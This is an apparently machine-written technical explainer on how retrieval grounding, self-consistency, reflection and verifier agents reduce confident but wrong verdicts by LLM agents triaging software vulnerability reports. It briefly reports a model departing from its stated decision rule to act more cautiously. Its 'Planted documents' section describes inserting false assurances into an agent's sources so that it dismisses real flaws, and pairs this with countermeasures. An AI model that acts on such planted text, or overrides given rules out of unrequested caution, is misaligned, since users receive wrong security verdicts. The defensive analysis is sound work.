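# Reducing plausible but wrong analysis by language-model agents: source grounding, repeated sampling, reflection and verifier agents

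## Why agents reach convincing wrong conclusions, and what a probabilistic mitigation is

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and produces new text by predicting what comes next. An agent uses such a model to work through a task in steps. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a command that opens a file, reads the result, and chooses the next step, until it reports an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of progress on the task.

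In an analysis task, an agent produces a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a judgment about whether a security warning matters. The conclusion can be plausible but wrong, meaning it is incorrect but seems sound to someone who does not check it.

Suppose a company runs an online service that relies on hundreds of free software libraries. People regularly publish reports of flaws in these libraries, but most reports do not matter to any one service, often because the service never calls the broken function. The company gives 1,000 reports to an agent, which returns a verdict of "affected" or "not affected" on each, with a paragraph of reasons. The agent gets 200 of the verdicts wrong, and nobody at the company knows which ones.

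These figures are invented but realistic. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 75 real cases of this kind. Human annotators had taken roughly half an hour per case to establish the right answer, and the median project had about 273,000 lines of code. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached the right verdict 89.3% of the time and the weakest 71.1%. Only 29.3% of the projects were affected, so a program that always answered "not affected" would have scored 70.7%, almost as high as the weakest model.

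### Four sources of error

The 200 wrong verdicts have different causes, and a technique that removes one kind of error may leave another untouched.

Some wrong conclusions come from facts the model lacks. For example, an agent may write that a flaw in an obscure library was "fixed in 3.2.1" when the model's training text contained almost nothing about which release fixed it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. By their analysis, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. They argue that later training does not fix this because most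 tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

Longer reasoning cannot supply the missing fact either, and it can make its absence harder to notice. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, without web access, for famous journal articles on computer science topics where most of the important papers appeared at conferences. With reasoning off, the models mostly ignored the instruction and named real conference papers or preprints. With reasoning on, these violations fell from 74.8% to 13.2% of the papers GPT-5.2 listed and from 66.0% to 26.0% of those Gemini listed. But both models now also assigned real conference papers to journals that had never published them, and they invented more papers.

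Other errors start when the agent misreads a document. The published notice says that versions before 2.4.1 are vulnerable, and the service runs 2.4.1. The agent takes the notice to include 2.4.1 and reports the service as affected. In Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, misread or dropped observations started 11% of the 95 failed agent runs, compared with 42% for wrong decisions on adequate information and 26% for fabrications.

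An agent can also make a mistake partway through a chain of steps, drawing the wrong conclusion even though it has the facts and the rule. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, isolated this error by having models play poker and write out four things before each move: the estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, the rule for deciding, and the decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the share at 0.167. It restated the rule, which was to raise when the chance of winning exceeds the share by more than 0.05, but then chose to call, saying the hand was only marginally strong. Decisions that did not follow from plausible inputs and the right rule made up 33.4% of Haiku's interpretable errors and 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

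Of Haiku's slips, 99.5% were on the cautious side, rather than spread in all directions as one would expect. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the slips dropped from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The flaw-checking agent could fail in the same way. It might find that the service uses the library only in its test code, correctly state that test code does not count, and still conclude "affected, to be on the safe side".

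The last source of error is a misconception that the model repeats every time, which is similar to a slip that always errs in the same direction. For example, the agent might treat any project containing a vulnerable library as affected, whether or not the project's code can reach the vulnerable function. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 often labelled unreachable flaws as real ones. If 60 of the 200 wrong verdicts come from this misconception, running the agent again will produce mostly the same 60 errors.

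Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, show how to tell a repeated error from a random one. They asked two versions of the same model a multiple-choice question about a pregnant patient, shuffling the order of the options. One version changed its answer with the order, while the other always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark counts both as the same mistake, but methods that detect errors through inconsistency will miss the repeated one. A very consistent model may even deserve more suspicion. In the medical case study of *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark scores.

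### How slips accumulate

Slips matter most in long tasks. If steps fail independently and nothing repairs a failure, an agent that takes 50 steps per verdict and gets each step right 99% of the time has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of completing a run without error. It would get 395 of the 1,000 reports wrong. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% raises the chance of an error-free run to 95.1%. Under the same assumptions, an agent would need to slip only about once in 225 steps to get 200 of the 1,000 reports wrong.

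Real agents do not follow this arithmetic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula but finds that models' accuracy varies over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software requests, GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of 20-segment runs, but it passed 72.7%. Part of that gap arose because the grading of long runs skipped some of the intermediate checks that single segments had to pass. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) uses independent accumulation of errors as a baseline for comparison, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. The 60.5% figure is therefore a reason to worry about long chains, but it does not reliably predict how any particular agent will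 perform.

### Why fluent text does not separate right from wrong

The company can't tell which of the 1,000 verdicts are right by how convincing they sound, because the same process writes them all. The model states a made-up version number in the same grammar and with the same precision as one that appeared many times in its training data.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how much the text accompanying an answer helps a reader who cannot check the answer. They showed high-school graduates eight answers each to very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who also saw the model's full reasoning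 did so 60.4% of the time.

Judging from Palod and colleagues' figures, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers from about 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed from a little over half. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. One-sided explanations written after the fact look worse, since readers who saw them accepted about 58% of wrong answers, compared with about 47% for readers who saw arguments for and against the answer. Each group had only 25 people, so the small differences are weak evidence, but every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

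In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Experience with an assistant's mistakes gives people only limited protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad explanation. GPT-5.5 was right about whether a project was affected in 89.3% of the cases in *VEX-Bench*, but it gave the right category of reason in only 78.2%. Some of that gap comes from strict labelling, because Shi and colleagues found that several cases had two valid reasons. Still, someone who spot-checks only the verdicts will overestimate the quality of the reasoning.

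### The four techniques

Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents and puts them in the model's context so that it answers from them. In the example, these would be the published notice of the flaw and the service's list of installed versions. Retrieval is meant to supply the missing fact. Builders can also record provenance, meaning which source, version and passage each claim came from, so that someone can check the passage and notice that "before 2.4.1" became "up to 2.4.1".

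Self-consistency samples several answers to one question from one model and returns the most common. It is meant to filter out slips in multi-step reasoning, and it assumes that faulty reasoning leads to scattered answers while sound reasoning leads to the same one. It doesn't correct a misconception, because the same wrong answer recurs across samples and wins the vote.

In reflection, a model reviews its own answer and may revise it. This is aimed at slips and misread documents, which a second look can in principle reveal. The model has more evidence to use in its review when it receives external feedback, which is information from outside the model that bears on whether the answer is right, such as a test result.

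A verifier agent is a separate model call or agent that accepts or rejects another's answer. It is also meant to catch slips and misreadings, and it may catch a misconception if it runs on a different model that does not share that misconception. It can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection).

### Mitigation and guarantee

All four are probabilistic mitigations, techniques that make errors less frequent without ruling out an error in any given case. The important measure is the residual error rate, the share of delivered answers that are still wrong after a technique is applied. If a round of reflection corrects 110 of the 200 wrong verdicts but spoils 10 of the 800 right ones, the company is left with 100 wrong verdicts in 1,000, a residual error rate of 10%. Reflection has halved the errors, but the company still cannot be certain that any particular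 verdict is right.

It matters whether an error rate is calculated over all reports or only over those that receive a verdict. If a verifier blocks 120 wrong verdicts and 80 right ones, and 80 of the 800 it lets through are wrong, the error rate among those 800 is also 10%. But the other 200 reports now have no verdict, and somebody has to deal with them.

A correctness guarantee is an assurance, under stated assumptions, that an accepted answer meets a stated specification. Ordinary software can offer one for narrow questions. If its code has no bugs and its list of vulnerable versions is accurate, a program can always correctly determine whether the installed version of a library is on that list. But the company asked whether the flaw affects its service, and those two questions often have different answers. Shi and colleagues ran two widely used scanners that work mainly by matching names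 and versions. The scanners gave the right verdict in 33.3% and 38.7% of cases, far below the weakest agent. Whether anyone could eliminate error from language models altogether is a separate dispute, and the mitigations are useful either way.

### Independent and correlated errors

Every technique misses some errors, so it makes sense to use more than one. This helps more when the techniques miss different errors.

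If two checks each miss 10% of errors, either one alone lets through 20 of the 200 wrong verdicts. If their misses are independent, meaning that one check missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, the second check catches 18 of the 20 that the first missed, and two (1%) get through. If both checks miss the same 20, all 20 (10%) get through, and the second check adds expense without catching any more errors. Errors that tend to occur together in this way are called correlated errors.

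Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both shares at 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same true-or-false claims and measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. At that correlation, the formula gives 3.25%, more than three times the figure for independent checks, so six or seven wrong verdicts would get through instead of two. The researchers add that errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges text that another has written, as a verifier agent does.

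Using models from different companies helps less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

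Voting can suffer severely when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

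## Retrieving sources before the agent reasons

Retrieval grounding supplies missing facts by putting documents into the model's context, the text it reads before it writes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, liken this to answering with the book open. An agent can still use an outdated source, look in the wrong place, or draw the wrong conclusion from the right passage, and the remedy depends on which of these errors occurred.

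### Choosing and indexing the collection

Someone first has to decide what the agent can search. The flaw-checking agent needs the service's source code as well as the notices and the list of installed versions, because the verdict usually depends on whether the service calls the broken function.

A small, curated collection contains fewer bad documents but leaves more questions unanswered. Magesh and colleagues tested a legal tool, Ask Practical Law AI, that searched only about 90,000 practice guides and similar resources edited by its maker's lawyers. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of their queries, compared with 18% and 25% for two tools that searched case law. A search of the open web nearly always returns something, but the results include more bad documents. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, compromise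 by searching a trusted archive on the subject first and using the web only if the archive returns nothing useful.

Most systems then cut long documents into passages. Short passages are easier to match to a query, but a cut can separate a statement from its qualification. For example, "Versions before 2.4.1 are vulnerable" may land in one passage and "only if the optional parser is switched on" in the next. Long passages keep the qualification but bring in more irrelevant text. A common solution is to search over short passages and then show the model the text around each match. Showing more text seems to help, at least up to a point. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), the share of a small model's cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400.

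The index determines what counts as a match. A keyword index finds exact strings, such as a function name or a flaw's identifier, but misses paraphrases. An embedding index uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can connect "buffer overflow" with "memory corruption", but it can also confuse terms that only sound alike. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept. The flaw-checking agent could confuse versions 2.4.1 and 2.4.2 in the same way.

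### Writing the query and ranking the results

The user's question often makes a poor search query. One of the legal questions was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, but the tool would have had to do some legal analysis before it could search for that. An agent can do this analysis by naming the issue before it searches. For example, if a user asks "Are we affected by this report?", the agent can search for the library, the function and the version range.

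Many systems run a keyword search and an embedding search together and merge the two ranked lists. Chaganti used a standard method for this, reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage at rank r₁ in one list and r₂ in the other the score

1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂),

where k is a constant, commonly 60. A passage that comes fifth in both lists scores 0.031. One that comes first in one list and thirtieth in the other scores 0.028, so the method favours passages that both searches rank fairly high.

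Even a sensible search misses many relevant papers. Chaganti's collection of 1,062 documents included every paper the agent needed for its 63 research questions, but the search found fewer than half of them. Chaganti used a generous definition of "needed", counting any paper cited by a real article on the question. Returning more passages would catch some of the missing papers, but it would also add passages that resemble the answer without containing it, which make models less accurate.

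An embedding search always returns its best matches, even if the collection does not contain the answer, so nothing in the output shows that the search has failed. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page.

### Sufficient context

The agent therefore needs to judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (2024) has a model make this judgement by asking whether someone could infer the answer to the question from the documents. This test is stricter than relevance, since a notice about the right library is relevant but does not show whether the service calls the vulnerable function. Sufficient passages can still be inaccurate, so a notice with the wrong version number can lead the agent to a wrong answer.

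Giving a model insufficient documents can be worse than giving it none. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* cites an earlier experiment in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without any documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Presumably the model was more likely to say "I don't know" when it had no documents. *CLADE* (2026) studies what makes a model guess instead of abstaining, comparing passages that name the thing asked about with passages that name only its family or name neither. A notice about a different flaw in the same library would be family-level evidence, and an agent will come across many such notices.

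Models often misjudge whether they have enough evidence to answer a question. Those tested in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which their documents were insufficient, and refused up to 29.7% of those for which they had enough. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes work by Setiawan in which explicitly telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. For many questions, the documents support only part of an answer. The model should then give that part and state what is missing, as in "the installed version is vulnerable, but these files do not show whether the service calls the function".

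Training a model to judge sufficiency helps more. In *GRACE* (2026), search agents were right about 70% of the time when judging whether they had enough evidence to answer questions that required combining several documents. A small model trained to make this judgment was right 83.7% of the time. If 300 of the company's 1,000 reports lacked a needed document, a judge with that accuracy on both complete and incomplete reports would approve about 49 of the 300 and send back about 114 of the other 700.

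After the judgement, the agent can answer, search again, search more widely or abstain. Haque and colleagues' system combines these options. The model first answers from memory, and the system returns that answer if a check of its separate claims gives a high enough confidence score. Otherwise, the system searches the trusted archive, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest and checks each claim against them. If the new answer fails the check, the system repeats the process with the open web, and if that fails too, it gives no answer. The researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and had another model compare the system's answers with the small model's unaided ones. The system did best on questions about who held a position in a given period, where the judge preferred its answers 83.7% of the time.

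The early exit is risky because it relies on the model's confidence in its own memory, and a model can be confident about a fact it has made up. Searching every time would be safer for the flaw-checking agent. Haque and colleagues also found that their system kept making confident claims in response to questions with a false premise. This may be due more to the small model than to retrieval, because the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on such questions.

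### One search or several

A single search uses a predictable amount of compute and is easy to test. It works when the question's wording is enough to find the relevant passage. In the flaw-checking task it often isn't, because the agent must read the notice to learn the function's name before it can search the code for that function. An agent that can search again after reading the first results can handle these cases.

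An agent can also stop searching too early. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that ran a search, saw plausible snippets in the results and answered without opening any of the passages. The paper's remedy is a rule in the harness that blocks an answer after a search until the agent has opened a passage, but the agent may still open the wrong one.

Other agents never search for part of what they need. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates evidence that the search tool cannot reach from evidence that the agent never requests. When the agent kept a list of unresolved sub-questions and the passages supporting each answer, failures from missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 with one search tool and from 383 to 274 with another. But the agent also marked more sub-questions as resolved too soon and abstained more often, so the final answers improved less than those figures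 suggest.

Early mistakes also stay in the context. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. Another search is most likely to help if it finds something new. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), whether an agent adopted a correction was linked to whether it had retrieved or opened particular pages.

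### What still goes wrong

Some errors occur because the needed passage is missing from the collection, the search fails to find it, or the passage it finds is out of date. Asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that had not been overturned, but that case described an older ruling that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The tool presented the old standard as current law. Text similarity cannot detect this problem, since an overruled decision reads just like a valid one. The collection has to store each document's date and status, and the search has to use them.

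In other cases, the model disregards the right passage even though it is in the context. A knowledge conflict occurs when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a general rule common in its training text instead of a retrieved exception. The opposite also happens, and may be the larger worry. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an earlier study, *ClashEval*, in which models replaced their own correct answer with an incorrect retrieved one in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the error was more implausible. A notice that says 2.4.7 instead of 2.4.1 contains a plausible error, so a model may be more likely to accept it.

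No setting is right for both cases. If the model's memory is wrong about 20% of version numbers and the notices are wrong about 3%, an agent that always follows the notices makes 30 errors in 1,000 instead of 200. That is better overall, although the 30 errors may be harder to spot because each now comes with a source. Where the company can afford it, the agent could report disagreements between the notice and its memory for a person to review.

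Finally, a model can use the right passage and still get the answer wrong. In one decision about the online game *Second Life*, the court noted that the game's company had announced it would recognise its users' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool reported the company's position as the court's own.

A builder can often check whether the search caused a wrong answer by giving the agent the correct passage and running it again. If the answer is now right, the search was at fault, but if it is still wrong, a better search engine will not help. In a similar test by Chaganti, the model cited about 40% of the needed papers with ordinary search and about 60% when it was given all of them. So search accounted for part of the loss, but the model also left out papers it had been given.

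### The legal research study

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial retrieval tools, and GPT-4 without retrieval, on 202 legal questions they had written or collected. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them, so that they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers scored the answers by hand. A second scorer, working separately on 48 of the answers, agreed with the first 85.4% of the time.

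An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer. Correct answers without sources counted as incomplete, as did refusals. The lower half of the table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. These percentages can add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

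| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | just over 1 in 6 |
| *Cause: poor retrieval* | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| *Cause: source does not apply* | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| *Cause: reasoning error* | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| *Cause: agreeing with the user's mistake* | 6% | 0% | 3% |

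All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's and nearly half of the other two tools' contained a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues found that the complete answers from those two tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison is also a little unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers' prompt told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

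Lexis+ AI mostly needed better sources, while Westlaw's tool often had relevant documents but reasoned badly from them. These explanations are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not the exact text its model received. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

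Both vendors objected to the study. Its first version covered only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and the company told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that this was the wrong product to test. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and not received it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination widely, and that it had released a better version after the tests. The definition is wide, but one that counted only invented cases would not be much use to a lawyer, because a tool could get a perfect score by citing the same real case in reply to every question.

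The objection about versions has grown stronger, since the study tested products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover the tools both companies released in 2025. It also describes an April 2026 American appeals court ruling on a brief that a law office had prepared with Westlaw's newer assistant. The cases in the brief were real, but it contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief cannot establish an error rate, but it does show that this kind of mistake had not disappeared.

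### Later comparisons with and without retrieval

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal assignments with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, quotes these counts in *Ready for Primetime* (2025). The counts with Vincent AI and without AI are nearly equal, so the safest reading is that the retrieval tool added no hallucinations to what students produced on their own.

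According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), o1-preview improved the quality of the students' work more than Vincent AI did, even though Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The two tools also differed in much more than retrieval, so the trial does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

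*HalluHard* comes closer, because Fan and colleagues ran the same models with and without web search. They asked difficult questions in four fields, with two follow-up questions each, and told the models to cite sources. A judging program looked up a sample of the claims and counted each as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. For coding questions, the program graded each answer as a whole, checking for invented packages and functions. The models date from late 2025.

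| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude on coding, but these increases could easily be due to chance. Most of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' set, but the models searched the general web rather than a legal database, so we can't infer from this result how the newer legal products perform.

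These percentages count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they are not rates of false statements. A model without search has to cite from memory, which is hard, so some of the improvement from search comes from better citation rather than better knowledge. Even with search, close to a third of the checked output failed.

### When the evidence is wrong

Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* bears most directly on the flaw-checking agent. They studied models that look for security flaws in code with help from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one version with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. With each function, a model received no notes, true notes from the analyser, or notes that the researchers had falsified. They falsified notes by reporting a missing safety check as present (a false assurance)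 or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations.

Retrieval does little for an agent that already has the facts it needs. Giving the model everything the analyser reported, all of it true, raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. In an earlier test by the same researchers, one model reasoned through short programs and made 337 claims about their structure, none of them wrong. This suggests that the models could already identify what the analyser reported, and that their mistakes were errors of judgement.

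False assurances, which said that a missing check was present, reduced accuracy more than false alarms, which said that a present check was missing. With false assurances, the model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flawed functions, compared with 75% when it had true notes about the same operations. Two other models lost 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and with them deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%. The model looked for the check and found it after a false alarm, but tended to move on after a false assurance. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

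Deepseek-chat could have caught most of the false claims. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim on its own, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly rejected only 2% of the true assurances. Not every model disputed alarms more often than assurances, since one did the reverse and another was hardly affected by either. But when the researchers registered the prediction that models would show this pattern and tested it on seven new ones, it held on average and for six of the seven.

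For the company, the dangerous input is a scanner's statement that "the vulnerable function is unreachable", because it gives the agent a reason to close the report without checking. Telling the model to be careful does not reliably fix this. When Liu and Gao reworded such assurances as claims to be verified, accuracy rose by 18 points on the functions where they first tried it, but by only 7 points on new ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Removing the assurances also had a drawback, since the true ones were useful.

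Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The audit then received the confirmed notes and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce it when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 points, which again could be chance. A careful reader could refute every false note from the function itself. A mistaken guarantee about code elsewhere in the project would be harder to catch, so real tools may mislead models more than the notes in this test did.

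### Planted documents

The notes in that experiment were falsified for research, but other people have reasons to write false documents. Anyone who can add text to the collection, or publish it where the agent searches, can influence the agent's conclusions. Grounding then misleads the user, because the agent relies on the planted statement over its own correct knowledge and cites it as evidence.

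It is still unclear how easily this works in practice. Liu and Gao describe one study in which misleading text submitted with code hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers. In another study they describe, with 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. An attacker would presumably use assurances rather than warnings, because models tend not to check assurances. The company can restrict who may add to its collection and give more weight to publishers who are accountable for what they publish. It can also require a second, independent source before the agent dismisses a report based on an outside document.

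## Recording where each claim came from and checking the source

The company can restrict which documents its agent trusts, but anyone judging the agent's verdict also needs to know which documents the agent relied on. A citation often points to a whole web page, and the page may have changed since the agent read it. A provenance record has enough detail for another person to find the words the agent read and follow the steps from them to the claim.

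### What a provenance record holds

Suppose the flaw-checking agent calls the service "affected" because it runs version 2.4.1 of a library. One claim behind that verdict might have this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Versions up to 2.4.1 are vulnerable |
| Source | The security notice from the library's maintainers, with its web address |
| Version | Second revision, 3 March, with a fingerprint of the text |
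| Passage | "Versions before 2.4.1 are vulnerable", characters 412 to 448 |
| Retrieved | 14 March, 09:12 |
| Intermediate notes | After opening the notice, the agent noted "vulnerable up to 2.4.1". It then compared this with the list of installed versions. |

A reviewer can find the mistake in seconds by comparing the claim, which has "up to 2.4.1", with the passage, which has "before 2.4.1". The note shows that the agent misread the notice before it compared any versions. Without the record, the reviewer would have to find the notice, guess which sentence the agent relied on, and hope that nobody had edited the notice since.

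A verdict needs several of these records. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each entry holds one claim but can point to several places, and a claim that two things disagree must point to both. Similarly, the claim that the installed version is vulnerable should point to both the notice and the list of installed versions.

Some claims have no passage to quote. If the agent says that the service never calls the vulnerable function, it has probably searched the code and found nothing. The record should then contain the search terms, the folders searched and the result. For some tools, the system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* repeats the recorded call and checks the claim against the new result. A reviewer could also read the record and notice that the search left out a folder.

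The fingerprint in the table is a short code that a program computes from the text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that uses fingerprints to mark files as current, stale or unverified. It also flags any citation that the agent wrote before the latest version of the file. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed since the program recorded the fingerprint.

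It is safer for the harness to fill in the source, version and time, and for the model to supply only the claim, the passage and its notes. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate links that the harness logs as they happen, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent merely declares. A citation written by the model is a declared link, which they consider the weakest kind. The harness can log that the agent opened the notice at 09:12, but deciding whether the notice supports the claim takes judgement.

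The web standards organisation W3C has a standard format for recording where information came from, called PROV. It describes entities such as documents, activities such as searches, and the people or programs responsible for them. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents.

A builder also has to decide how much text to keep. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) compares storing every document an agent retrieves with having the agent save excerpts along with their sources. The excerpts were much shorter, and a model extracted biographical facts from them more accurately. But excerpts leave out whatever the agent overlooked, so it makes sense to give the model the excerpts and also keep the full documents for reviewers.

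### Measuring citations

Someone who has the records can check in turn whether each cited source exists, is on the topic, supports the claim, and was used by the agent. Researchers usually summarise the check for support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.

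Suppose the paragraph explaining a verdict makes ten claims that need a source. Eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. If the agent had given a citation only for its easiest claim, and that citation supported it, precision would be 100% and recall 10%.

An agent can also score well on precision by citing sources for claims nobody doubts. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites three documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for its claim that the coma lasted three months.

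Papers define citation precision and recall differently, so their figures are often not comparable. The grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) are lenient on precision, counting a citation if it supports some of a claim's key points. A claim that needs a citation and has none scores zero on recall. Chaganti uses "citation recall" to mean the share of a reference list that the agent cites.

### Fabricated and dead references

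A link can be dead because the page was removed or because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counts a dead link as fabricated if the archive has never saved a copy. Across ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% of all links were fabricated.

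Rao and colleagues call their fabrication figures a lower bound. That seems too confident, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as fabricated.

They also report that deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long cited report, fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with simpler search. Google's agent accounts for that gap, because it fabricated 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links in the comparison. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than the average for models with simpler search.

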